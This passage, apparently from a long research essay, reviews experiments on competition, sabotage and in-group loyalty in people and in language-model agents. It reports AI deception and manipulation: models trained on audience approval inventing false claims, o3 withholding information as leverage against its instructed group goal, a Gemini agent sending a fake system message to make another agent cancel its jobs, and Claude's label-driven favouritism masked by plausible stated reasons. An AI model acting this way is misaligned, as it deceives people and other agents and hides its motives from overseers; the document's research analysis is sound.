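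Harbring and Irlenbusch then ran the experiment for 30 rounds with 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt. In each group, one student acted as the employer and set the prizes, and the other three chose how much effort to make. In most versions, they also chose how much to sabotage each other. Effort and sabotage rose with the prize gap, as the model predicts. When the employer offered more money in total, the workers put in more effort but sabotaged just as much. Working harder helps a worker win as well as repaying a generous employer, while sabotaging less would only repay the employer.

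The workers sabotaged significantly less when the instructions spoke of an employer, employees, work and sabotage than when the standard, neutral instructions asked them to choose two numbers, A and B. The payoffs were the same in both versions. Because the workplace story and the word "sabotage" were introduced together, the experiment doesn't show which of them made the difference. A language model might also treat the same harmful command differently depending on its name, so a developer who tests for sabotage should try both neutral and explicit labels.

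### Harm that nobody pays for

Choosing a number is very different from undermining a colleague. In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) had 160 students do real work in groups of eight, printing letters and putting them into hand-addressed envelopes for half an hour. Afterwards, each student counted everyone else's envelopes and rated the quality of one from each pile. A US Postal Service letter carrier did the same, providing an independent standard.

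Some students earned a dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality. Others also competed for a $25 prize for the highest output. For half of the competitors, other students' counts and ratings affected their pay and helped decide who won.

The prize alone raised production by about 1.1 envelopes per student. When the students' own ratings helped decide the winner, production fell by about 2.5 envelopes from that level, to less than without any prize. One reason seems to be that only 60% of the students in this group expected their rivals to report their work correctly, compared with 88% of all the students.

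Without a prize, students credited one another with slightly more work than the letter carrier did. When their ratings could win them the prize, they credited their rivals with about two envelopes too few. Payoffs can explain why students underreported their rivals' work, but not by how much. Reporting zero for every rival would have given a student the best chance of winning, yet most apparently reported well above zero.

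When there was a prize but the ratings couldn't affect it, students still undercounted their rivals' envelopes by almost one. The payoffs don't explain this, since nobody gained from it. Carpenter and colleagues suggest an emotional, perhaps unconscious, response to competing, and estimate that it accounts for 47% of the sabotage in the group whose ratings counted. That figure is shaky because the undercount could be chance (p = 0.09) and the estimate is valid only if the emotional and strategic parts simply add up. But the comparison is the right one for separating hostility from incentive, because it keeps the contest and removes any benefit from harming a rival.

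### Forty-five experiments on one question

Scholars have argued for centuries about whether competition generally makes people behave worse. Adam Smith expected markets to civilise people, and Karl Marx expected the reverse. In an experiment by Falk and Szech, people were more willing to give up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they traded in a market. Later experiments with other designs gave conflicting results.

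In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) examined how much the measured effect of competition depends on the experiment's design. They invited research teams to design online experiments, each with a competitive condition and a control. Ninety-five teams submitted designs, of which Huber and colleagues picked 50 at random, and 45 of those teams delivered working software. They randomly assigned 18,123 people to the designs, about 400 to each. All the researchers had registered their analyses in advance, so no team could hide an unwelcome result.

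The teams interpreted the question very differently. In one design, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores, and the researchers measured immorality by how much they exaggerated. Participants earned 10 pence per reported answer, and competitors earned another 70 pence if they reported more than a randomly chosen rival. In another, the person in a group of 25 who completed the most of a tedious task won £10, and then everyone decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. In a third, competitors received only symbolic medals. Each person could then spend one token to add as many as 30 to another person's account or take as many as 30 away.

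On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse (d = −0.085, 95% confidence interval −0.147 to −0.022). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the control condition behaved better than about 53% of the competitors, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

Results varied across designs much more than chance would produce. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.19 across designs, about twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. By the project's strict standard, four experiments showed a harmful effect and one a beneficial effect. A researcher who ran one design at random could expect a result anywhere between −0.48 and 0.31.

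Neither side of the old argument over whether competition corrupts people can therefore rely on a single experiment, however large. The average effect across designs was harmful, but in some designs competition had no effect or helped. The average is also less certain than the number of participants suggests. There was no clear harmful effect in the half of the designs that other teams rated highest, and the average shrinks to about −0.06 without four designs in which people dropped out of the two conditions at different rates.

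If the harming rule explains the variation, competition should do most damage when bad behaviour helps a person win, as it did in 26 of the designs, including the one with self-reported scores. Huber and colleagues found no strong evidence of this, but they had too few designs to detect anything but a large difference. Whether bad behaviour helped a person win, the type of moral behaviour and whether there was a cash prize together explained at most 6.4% of the variation. All the participants were strangers competing online for small sums, so rivalry between colleagues or whole groups may work differently.

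The small average offers developers little reassurance, because it comes from people who competed once, for a few minutes, with their usual scruples. A developer runs a model through a particular environment thousands of times, and that environment may be one where the effect is worse than average. If exaggerating wins there, every update makes exaggeration more likely.

### Aggression without a relative reward

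Trained agents can learn to attack one another even at w = 0. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) showed this in a game called Gathering. Two agents, each with its own neural network, collected apples worth one point each. They could also fire a beam at each other. Hitting the other player earned no points, but a player hit twice was out of the game for a while.

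Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a player who was hit stayed out of the game. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired most often when apples were scarce or when players who were hit stayed out for a long time.

The number of apples an agent can collect is enough to explain both results. Suppose that ten apples grow in the time a rival would be away, and that aiming and firing takes as long as picking one apple. Sharing then gives an agent five apples, while removing the rival gives it nine. If a hundred apples grow but the agent has time to pick only 20, sharing gives it 20 and attacking gives it 19. Under the harming rule, an agent can't gain at w = 0 from a harmful act that lowers its own result. When apples are scarce, the act raises the agent's result, so c is negative.

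In a hunting game, the same kind of learner closed in on prey with others more often when the reward for a joint capture was higher. Researchers still use Gathering, and in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) language models write the players' strategies. The lesson for developers is that giving every agent its own score doesn't prevent sabotage if the agents share something scarce, such as processor time or a limited number of searches.

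### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied deception in language models that they trained to win over an audience. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks: writing sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from real candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

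For each item, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini and given different life stories, read both messages, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. One method trained the model to reproduce the message that most of the audience chose and the reasoning that led to that message. The other, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's thoughts.

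El and Zou then compared each trained model with its original version, using the same kind of audience. To measure deception, they gave GPT-4o each message with its source and asked whether the message misrepresented the product or spread disinformation. They checked 100 of these judgements by hand and found good agreement with GPT-4o on false content. The table gives the results for text feedback. Two equally appealing models would each win 50% of the time.

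| Task and model | Win rate against the original | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The false claims were often small. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. A post about a bombing reported 80 deaths, when the article said at least 78. The models made such claims despite instructions to be truthful. Populist language in the campaign statements also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

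El and Zou's best-known figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Some of the other headline figures pair a gain from one model or training method with a harm from another. For example, the 6.3% gain in sales comes from training Llama on the preferred messages alone, where deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing paired with that gain comes from text feedback.

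Success and deception didn't always rise together. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. When El and Zou trained Qwen only on the preferred sales pitches, misrepresentation rose by 57%, from about 9 pitches to 15, but the pitches were hardly more popular.

A second set of experiments gave the simulated people an age, sex, education and income instead of a life story. Misrepresentation in sales rose again, by an average of 18%, and so did populism, by an average of 19%. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. In at least one case, real people, like the simulated buyers, preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original's, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

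### Competition or approval

El and Zou attribute the harm to competition, but their experiments can't separate the effect of competition from the effect of trying to please an audience, which any persuader does. The same model wrote both messages, and neither message could damage the other. Developers also commonly train chat models on which of two answers people prefer, and they don't call this a market.

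The model deceived buyers, not its rivals. A buyer who ends up with the wrong watch case loses money, but that loss doesn't enter the model's reward, so the model's w towards the buyer is zero. A false claim then raises the model's reward whenever it attracts more buyers than it puts off, and a salesman with no competitors would have the same incentive to make one. The simulated buyers saw only the two pitches, so they couldn't check them against a product description.

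Further training alone can also change a model's habits, and El and Zou did not train a comparison model without audience feedback. Running several versions of the training with the same number of examples in each would separate the possible causes.

| The model learns from | What the comparison would isolate |
|---|---|
| one of the two messages, picked at random | further training on its own messages |
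| messages that pass a fixed rating, each judged alone | audience approval without a contest |
| the message that wins the comparison | the added effect of a contest |
| the winning message, with an audience that has read the source | the audience's inability to check |

A contest could well encourage more exaggeration. Suppose buyers rate an honest pitch 7 out of 10 and an exaggerated one 8. If any pitch rated above 6 counts as a success, training reinforces both equally. In a contest between the two, it reinforces only the exaggerated one. But if the reward is the rating itself, the exaggerated pitch earns more even without a rival. The effect of a contest therefore depends on whether an honest pitch could earn the full reward without one.

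El and Zou also tested the models only on new items from the training task. A model that invents a silicone case may have learned to please buyers, to add concrete details to any text, or to be less truthful in general. The last would be the most worrying, but the experiment doesn't distinguish it from the others.

### Telling models that they are rivals

A prompt can put models into competition without further training. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had four leading models of the time (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) discuss a task over several rounds. In the competitive version, they told the models that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner and that the loser "will be removed from the platform". They also told the models that completing the task came first.

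Another model scored the messages for boasting, personal attacks, alarmist language and flattery, and the researchers combined these scores into a measure of over-competition. Quality means accuracy for the search questions and factual correctness for the other tasks.

| Task | Over-competition, ordinary debate | Over-competition, survival prompt | Quality, ordinary debate | Quality, survival prompt |
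|---|---|---|---|---|
| hard search questions | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| research proposals | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

The models' messages contained far more boasting than attacks on one another, and the effect was largest when no answer was clearly correct. Comments from a neutral judge on the quality of each proposal reduced over-competition on the essays to 0.71 and raised factual correctness to 0.36. But accuracy on the search questions fell further, to 0.10, perhaps because the comments discouraged the guesses that such questions need.

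In one version, the models voted on which proposal was worst, much as Carpenter and colleagues' students rated their rivals' envelopes. The votes mostly matched the proposals' quality, but as more models were eliminated, the explanations for the votes contained more attacks and more attempts to survive by blaming a rival.

Payoffs can't explain these results as they explain trained behaviour, because the models' parameters stayed fixed and no outcome reinforced anything. The models responded to what the prompt meant. The prompt introduced a contest, a single winner and a threat of removal together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Testing a prompt with a winner but no removal would help separate their effects. Another test could describe the same scoring rule without dramatic language to see whether the models still boast.

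### Few attacks when attacks don't pay

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, found much less aggression. Five small models lived in a simulated economy for 30 rounds. They used energy for every token they wrote, with larger models using more, and earned it by answering exam questions. A model that ran out became inactive unless another donated energy to it. Hansen and colleagues prompted each model to maximise its own energy in the condition they call competitive, and the total energy in the cooperative condition.

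In the main experiment, the models never donated in the competitive condition. In the cooperative condition, the model that donated most spent 29% of its actions on donations. When Hansen and colleagues added an option to spend 10 energy to make a job worthless to everyone, only Qwen3-8B used it, four times in all and always in the competitive condition.

Maximising one's own energy means w = 0, an individualistic goal. Sabotaging a job uses 10 energy and returns nothing, so a purely self-interested agent would never do it. At w = −1, using 10 energy to deprive a rival of a job worth 800 would be well worthwhile, but no condition gave the models that goal. The results therefore don't show that these models are reluctant to harm competitors.

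The subtler behaviour that Hansen and colleagues report does increase a model's reward at w = 0. Before each round, the models recommended actions to one another. Under the competitive goal, they more often recommended the same job to several others while choosing a different one themselves. Models that solve the same job split its reward, so a model that steers the others to one job doesn't have to share the reward for its own job with them.

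In the cooperative condition, the models departed from the payoffs in the opposite direction, donating more energy than the payoffs justified. Moving energy from one model to another leaves the total unchanged, and reviving a model raises the total only if it then earns more than it spends. Almost all the donations went to the two largest models, which earned back less than half of what they spent. The smaller models followed the idea of rescuing a teammate, which lowered the total they had been told to maximise.

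### Withholding what is free to give

Some models withhold help even when they are not competing. In Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, ten copies of a model each started with different pieces of information. An agent needed four particular pieces to complete a task worth $10,000, and other agents held most of them. Asking and sharing were free, and an agent kept its own copy of anything it sent. Every agent was prompted to maximise the group's total revenue.

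A simple program that asked for everything it needed and answered every request completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that total and OpenAI's o3-mini 50%, but the more capable o3 reached only 17%. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. The table gives each result as a percentage of the simple program's total.

| Model | No automation | Requests automated | Replies automated |
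|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |

When the program answered every request, o3 did almost perfectly, so it could ask for information and complete tasks. But o3 did badly when it only had to answer the program's requests. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini failed because they held information back.

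The evidence of deliberate withholding is stronger for o3 than for o3-mini. In the ordinary version, o3-mini answered 95% of requests. Its result fell by two thirds only when the program began asking for everything at once, so it may have struggled with the number of requests. In 39% of their private notes, the o3 agents described deliberately withholding information or using it as leverage, which supports the researchers' reading. One agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes.

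At w = 1, the instructed goal, sharing is always worthwhile. At w = 0 it makes no difference to the sender, and under the harming rule withholding is worthwhile only if w is negative. But o3's notes suggest that it withheld pieces to get something in return more than to harm the other agents, which would make sense in a market but doesn't in this game. A small bonus of $1,000 for each piece shared nearly tripled the number of tasks o3 completed, although that was still only about half of the maximum.

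Yadav and colleagues also hid the other agents' revenue, in case seeing it encouraged rivalry. Output rose by 22% for o3 and 49% for GPT-5-mini but fell by 15% for Claude Sonnet 4. The same change also removed public system messages and the agents' notes from earlier rounds, so hiding revenue may not have caused the gains.

These models are no longer the latest, but the result matters for any study of competitive training because an agent that hoards information after training at w = −1 may have hoarded it before. A developer therefore needs to test the model before this training as well, along with a copy trained for the same length of time at w = 0.

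### What relative rewards should do to a network

Lazear's argument should also apply to neural networks, because it requires only a learner that repeats what earns more reward and a chance to harm a rival. Whether his remedy of shrinking the prize for winning also works depends on how the developer calculates the reward. Suppose two coding agents each earn one point per test passed, plus a bonus for beating the other. An agent that sabotages its rival has time to pass one fewer test, but its chance of winning rises by 25 percentage points. If the bonus is 8 points, the saboteur gains 2 − 1 = 1 point on average. If the bonus is 2 points, it loses half a point. Reducing the bonus below 4 points therefore removes the incentive.

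If the reward depends only on winning, making the prize smaller changes nothing under group-relative training, which ignores the scale of the rewards. The developer would instead have to base part of the reward on the agent's own result, or prevent the agents from accessing each other's work.

The extra undercounting in Carpenter and colleagues' experiment is a weaker guide to how AI agents will behave, since it probably depends on how people feel about rivals. But a network could still become more hostile than its reward justifies. If harming a rival raises its reward in nine training games out of ten, the updates from those nine also make harm more likely in the tenth. The network learns the exception only if training includes enough such games and it can distinguish them from the others.

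A developer can measure this by varying how many points an agent must give up to lower another agent's result by 3. At w = −0.5, the agent should give up at most 1.5 points. If it gives up as many as 2.4, it is acting as if w were −0.8, and the extra 0.3 is hostility beyond what the reward accounts for. In Huber and colleagues' similar design with tokens, giving up one token to take 30 from someone else makes sense only for a person whose w is below −1/30.

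The developer can test for a disposition by repeating the same offer after training, with a prompt explaining that each agent now keeps its own score. The agent should then refuse to give up any points. If it still gives some up, it may have misread the new rule, so the developer should also ask it to work out both agents' scores before it chooses.

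## Hostility between rival groups and loyalty within them

When two teams compete, the weight on others, w, is positive between teammates and negative between the teams. Deutsch's cooperative groups also competed in this way, but they met separately, so he could not observe how they would have treated their rivals. The social psychologist Muzafer Sherif brought rival groups face to face at a summer camp.

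### Robbers Cave

Sherif and his colleagues ran the camp in 1954 at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. According to Simply Psychology's *Robbers Cave Experiment*, they chose well-adjusted boys so that disturbed personalities or existing prejudice could not explain any hostility. They divided the boys at random into two groups, with some balancing of physical and social talents. The boys thought they were at a normal summer camp, and the researchers posed as counsellors, a janitor and a caretaker to watch them unnoticed.

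For most of the first week, the two groups, the Eagles and the Rattlers, did not know about each other. Sherif then had them compete in athletic contests. The groups called each other names, played pranks on each other and sometimes fought. They remained hostile when Sherif brought them together for meals and noncompetitive games.

Sherif then gave the groups goals that both wanted but neither could reach alone, such as repairing the camp's water supply and paying for a film. This worked slowly, according to Psychology Rocks' teaching sheet *Sherif's Robbers Cave (1954) Treasure Hunt Quiz* (2016). The boys were pleased to have fixed the water supply, but an hour later they were insulting each other at dinner. They pooled their money for the film and then sat on opposite sides of the aisle. By the end of the camp they were entertaining each other with songs and sketches, and they asked to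 go home on one bus.

Payoffs can explain why the boys tried to beat each other in the contests and why they repaired the water supply together, but not why they insulted each other at dinner, since the insults did not help either group win anything.

Critics doubt that the contests alone caused the hostility. According to an article in The Psychologist, the adults ignored or tacitly encouraged behaviour that they would normally have stopped, including bullying, name-calling and food fights. This surprised the boys, who may have concluded that the adults approved. Two of the camp's cooks threatened to quit unless Sherif took a firm stand on the swearing and food-throwing. According to PsyBlog, Michael Billig argued that the experimenters were a third group in the study, the most powerful one, and had an interest in creating conflict.

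The famous result also comes from only one of three camps, held in 1949, 1953 and 1954 according to Behavioral Scientist's *Journey to Robbers Cave*. In one of the other camps, contests produced little hostility, so the experimenters faked a raid on a cabin to make the boys blame the other group. Another article in The Psychologist suggests that these boys treated the contests as friendly because they already had friends in the other group.

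Tyerman and Spencer (1983), in *A Critical Test of the Sherifs' Robber's Cave Experiments*, studied British Boy Scouts at their camps and did not find the hostility that Sherif reported. Solidarity within the groups fell during the camps, although Sherif's theory predicted a rise. The scouts already belonged to an organisation with its own norms of cooperation, so the study did not exactly repeat Sherif's experiment on strangers. But it shows that contests between groups are not enough to make them hostile.

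### Cricket between castes

A later experiment had far more teams, and its organisers did not need to provoke anyone. Lowe (2021), in *Types of Contact*, recruited 1,261 men aged 14 to 30 in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh and randomly assigned 800 of them to cricket leagues, in 160 teams of five. The others served as reserves and a comparison group. The men came from three broad groups of castes, hereditary ranks that still influence who befriends whom. Random assignment determined how many of a player's teammates and opponents came from a different caste group.

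Prejudice was common before the leagues began. One upper-caste man told the surveyors that he would beat any teammate from a particular lower caste. During the matches, surveyors recorded friendly acts, such as high-fives and hugs, as well as arguments and insults. When opponents from different castes interacted, 68% of their interactions were hostile. The figure was 50 percentage points lower for teammates. Teammates argued more often than opponents, but only because they interacted much more.

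After the leagues, men who had had teammates from other castes had more friends from those castes, and men who had played against other castes generally had fewer. Lowe also observed who the men chose as teammates for future matches and who they swapped goods with. The table compares a player whose teammates or opponents all came from other castes with a player who had none from other castes.

| Outcome | Other-caste teammates | Other-caste opponents |
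|---|---|---|
| Overall index of behaviour towards other castes | +0.23 standard deviations | −0.38 standard deviations |
| Other-caste men chosen for a match with stakes, out of four | +0.71 | +0.88 |
| Other-caste men chosen for a match without stakes, out of four | +0.45 | +0.09 |
| Goods swapped across castes when players had a cash incentive | +11 points | −15 points |

The effects of teammates are fairly precise, but those of opponents are much less certain, and the drop in trade could easily be chance. One reason is that the share of a player's opponents who came from other castes ranged only from 35% to 98%, so the comparison between none and all goes beyond what happened in the leagues. Between the lowest and highest shares that occurred, the predicted difference in the overall index is 0.63 × 0.38, or about 0.24 standard deviations. Lowe also realised only partway through the experiment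 that the random choice of opponents could serve as a test.

The second row of the table suggests that opponents can learn to respect one another's ability without becoming friends. Men who had faced more opponents from other castes chose more men from those castes when the match had stakes, presumably because they had seen who played well. When the match had no stakes, having faced them made almost no difference to their choices. People may therefore learn from a contest who is good at something while becoming less friendly.

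The leagues reduced the differences between castes overall, so the benefits of having teammates from other castes seem to have outweighed the harm of playing against them. Lowe had originally planned to test how the type of pay changed the effect of playing together. Some teams were paid for team performance, while others received individual pay that gave teammates a reason to compete. The competitive pay did not undo the benefit of mixed teams or change how players treated each other during matches. Teammates still had to win matches together, so the pay determined only part of what they wanted. A developer who changes one part of an agent's reward may likewise leave most of the relationship between agents unchanged.

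Some of the harm spread to people outside the matches. Lowe asked players about reserves from other castes who rarely played. When the share of a player's opponents from other castes was ten percentage points higher, the share of these reserves he counted as friends was about 0.8 points lower. Good relations may not spread as easily. VoxDev's *Can contact between groups reduce prejudice?* describes a later Indian study, co-written by Lowe, in which the effects of meeting many people from another group, or of getting to know one of them well, did not fully extend to the rest of the group.

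### Misreading an opponent's motives

Lowe's explanation is that players mistook the effects of the game for facts about character. A bowler who argues with a batsman may be a friendly man who wants to win. Psychologists call this mistake the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to blame a person's character for behaviour that the situation produced.

Lowe models this as players updating their beliefs. Suppose, for example, that half of all men are friendly. A friendly man behaves well towards a teammate 90% of the time and towards an opponent 40% of the time. For an unfriendly man, the figures are 60% and 10%. A player sees one act by another man and estimates the probability that the man is friendly.

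| How the player reasons | Who acted | Estimate after a friendly act | Estimate after a hostile act | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| allows for the situation | teammate | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| allows for the situation | opponent | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| ignores the situation | teammate | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.575 |
| ignores the situation | opponent | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.425 |

A player who takes the situation into account knows that opponents have a reason to be hostile, so he lowers his estimate of a hostile opponent only a little and raises his estimate of a friendly one a lot. On average, his estimate stays at 0.50. A player who ignores the situation judges a hostile act the same way whether it comes from an opponent or a teammate. Because opponents are hostile more often, he ends up thinking worse of them than of teammates, even though the two groups were assigned at random.

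Lowe did not measure what the players believed, and players who reasoned correctly could have produced some of the same results. In this example, a man who befriends anyone he thinks at least 50% likely to be friendly will befriend 75% of his teammates and 25% of his opponents, even if he allows for the situation. The loss of friendships with the reserves fits misreading better, because someone who reasons correctly has no reason to think worse of a whole caste after playing against some of its members.

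### What a rival group adds

People can be loyal to their group without having a rival. In 1983 David Johnson, Roger Johnson and Geoffrey Maruyama combined studies of how much participants liked one another. People in cooperating groups liked each other more than people who competed individually or worked alone, whether or not their group had a rival, and they liked each other most when it didn't. In the 1981 review of achievement, adding competition between groups made little difference to how well people performed.

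Rivalry can still increase cooperation within a group by making it worthwhile for each member. In the earlier free-riding example with a group of five, a member who worked for an hour ended up 2 points worse off. Suppose the group also competes with another for a prize worth 30 points to every member, and an hour's work raises the group's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. The worker then gains an average of 3 points from the prize, for a net gain of 1 point.

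This works only if the prize is large. If the group wins only 30 points, each member's share is 6, and the extra hour brings in 0.6 points, too little to make up for the loss. When one group's chance of winning rises, each member of the other group also loses as much as each member of the first group gains. So a reward that makes an agent help its teammates also gives it a reason to obstruct the other team.

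Group members who meet repeatedly can also reward cooperation and punish defection, but they can get stuck in mutual defection just as easily. Competition between groups favours those that have settled on cooperation, because they earn more. According to the theory of super-additive cooperation, repeated meetings within a group and rivalry between groups can together sustain cooperation among members, even those who have just met, although neither does so reliably alone.

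### Rival teams of language models

*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tested this theory on three small language models. Six copies of one model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with the two moves labelled "action_a" and "action_b" so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" could not influence them. Every five rounds, an agent wrote a plan, criticised it and revised it. An agent could also leave a match early.

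In the first condition, the agents had no teams and each aimed for the highest personal score. In the second, they formed two teams of three, played only against the other team, and aimed for the highest group score. In the third, they played against teammates as well as rivals and aimed for the highest group and personal scores. The table shows how often the agents cooperated.

| Model | No teams | Rivals only | Teammates and rivals |
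|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the third condition, as the theory predicts, and cooperated more with teammates than with rivals. Cogito cooperated most in the second condition and treated teammates and rivals almost the same. It also scored worst on questions about the game, so Tonini and Galke suspect that it did not understand the game well enough to play strategically.

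Hansen and colleagues cite this study as evidence that competition between groups is essential for maintaining cooperation among such agents. The experiment does not support a claim that strong, because the third condition was also the only one in which an agent could cooperate with a teammate. Six of its fifteen matches were between teammates. If all matches had been equally long and Phi-4 had cooperated with rivals 13% of the time, as it did in the second condition, cooperating with teammates 88% of the time would have produced the overall rate of 43%.

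The agents' instructions also gave them a reason to cooperate with teammates, whether or not they felt any rivalry. The prompt used the payoffs described earlier (3 each, 1 each, or 5 and 0), so an agent that wants the highest total for its team should always cooperate with a teammate. Cooperating raises the pair's combined score from 5 to 6 if the teammate cooperates, and from 2 to 5 if the teammate defects.

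Cooperation in the first round of a match seems harder to explain, because the prompt concealed who the opponent was. Qwen3 cooperated in 39% of these rounds in the third condition, compared with 27% and 26% in the other two. Phi-4 cooperated in 43%, compared with 29% in each of the others. But the opponent in the third condition had a two in five chance of being a teammate. Suppose an agent cares about its team's score and expects the other player to cooperate half the time. Cooperating gains the team 2 points on average if the other player is a teammate and loses 1.5 if the other player is a rival, so the expected loss is only 0.1 points in the third condition, compared with 1.5 in the others.

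Testing the effect of rivalry would require another condition in which agents have teammates and a group score but no rival team. If they cooperated just as much there, the group score would be enough to explain the result. The models' parameters also stayed fixed, so any effect came from the prompt and could not show how training against a rival team changes a model.

### Favouring one's own model family

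Language models sometimes treat another agent differently depending on which company's model it appears to be. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, measured how models treat one another. It defines welfare regard as a tendency to consider, for another's own sake, whether an action will help or hurt them. The definition does not assume that models have welfare, and the tests measure only behaviour that looks like such concern.

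The researchers tested five models (Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) in seven settings. In one, a model manages another agent whose code receives abusive comments, and the researchers check whether the manager comforts that agent. In another, a model has filled a shared queue with its own computing jobs, and a newly arrived agent can't run anything unless the model gives up some places. Other settings include a forum where an agent is struggling with a proof, and a request to design an experiment that might distress the model it studies.

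Averaged across the settings, Opus 4.8 showed such regard in 38% of cases and the other four models in 27% to 32%. The models' ranking changed from one setting to another. Grok, for example, almost never comforted anyone but was the most willing to give up its places in the queue. Taken together, Claude, Gemini and GPT comforted an agent they managed in 43% of cases but supported a struggling peer in only 14%. The role of manager may simply suggest sending an encouraging message, as the word "teammate" can suggest sharing.

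Claude and Gemini treated agents from their own family better than other agents, while Grok treated other Grok agents worse. Averaged across settings, this difference in treatment was as large as 13 percentage points. Claude's bias appeared in five of the seven settings, but it did not replicate in one of them. Gemini's came mainly from the two settings where models could comfort another agent.

Cassel and colleagues then varied the other agent's label separately from the model behind it. In a resource-sharing task, Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 labeled "Opus 4.8" in 51% of cases, but to Opus 4.8 labeled "GPT-5.5" in only 15%. Only the label had a reliable effect. Claude rated both models as about equally capable, so a belief that its own family would use the resources better doesn't explain the difference.

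A developer who reads only Claude's stated reasons would miss the bias, because each decision would seem sensible. When Claude gave resources to an agent labelled as Claude, it usually described this as efficient. In the same situation with another label, it usually justified keeping the resources by saying that it had to focus on its own task.

In experiments by the psychologist Henri Tajfel and others, people favoured members of their own group even when the experimenters had just created the groups and the members had never met. The model result looks similar, because the label alone changed who received help. But a model may have learned a great deal about the names "Claude" and "GPT" during training, so giving agents meaningless labels such as "blue" and "green" would be a closer test.

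Cassel and colleagues did not train any model under a cooperative or competitive reward, and they don't know what causes the family bias. It could come from a model identifying with its own name, from trust in agents that reason as it does, or from something else in its training. The results therefore can't show that sharing a reward with copies of itself makes a model loyal to them. To test this, a developer would have to train the same starting model with and without a shared reward and compare how the two resulting models treat their own family.

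### Which parts of the human pattern appear in agents

Researchers have measured two kinds of group loyalty in agents. Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated more with teammates than with rivals, and some models gave more help to agents labeled as members of their own model family. In both cases the models were responding to a prompt.

In some experiments, agents have also attacked or deceived others over scarce resources, but they acted as individuals. Leibo and colleagues' apple gatherers are one example. Cassel and colleagues cite another, a simulation by Masumori and Ikegami (2025) in which GPT-4o attacked other agents in 83% of trials when resources were scarce, while Claude models mostly shared. In the queue experiment, a Gemini agent that could not run its jobs sent a Kimi agent a fake system message telling Kimi to cancel its own jobs. The payoffs can explain this behavior, and it did not require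 a rival group.

None of these agent experiments measured whether hostility continued outside the contest, like the insults at the boys' dinner, or spread to uninvolved members of the rival group, like the loss of friendships with Lowe's reserves. They also did not test whether a shared goal repairs relations between former rivals. Networks could develop either form of hostility without anything like anger. If every agent from one company is a rival during training, the company's name reliably predicts that harming its agents will earn reward. A network may then learn to harm agents with that name, including ones it has no reason to compete with.

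AI agents could also misread motives. A language model may read a log of another agent's behaviour and decide whether to trust it, although the training algorithm itself doesn't judge an opponent's character. To test for this, researchers could give the model two identical logs of hostile behaviour and say in one prompt that the other agent was competing for a prize. If the model distrusts both agents equally, it is ignoring the situation, as Lowe believes the cricketers did.

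To separate loyalty from hostility, a test also needs a stranger who belongs to neither team. Suppose the contest has ended, everyone now keeps their own score, and a trained agent's choices imply that w is 0.4 towards teammates, 0 towards strangers and −0.2 towards former rivals. Of the 0.6 gap between teammates and rivals, 0.4 is loyalty and 0.2 is hostility. An agent with weights of 0.6, 0 and 0 would show the same gap but would not tend to harm its former rivals. The developer could then swap the team names to check whether the agent responds to the name or to how the other agents behave.

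## What people carry over when the structure changes

Sharing a grade for five weeks made Deutsch's students hardly any friendlier outside class. Later researchers found more carry-over when they had people play under one set of rules and then make a decision where those rules no longer applied.

### Twenty minutes of practice

In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) first had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in a Harvard laboratory. After each round, a pair either played again or split up and got new partners. In one version, the chance of another round with the same partner was 7/8, so a game lasted eight rounds on average. In the other, it was 1/8, so most games ended after one round.

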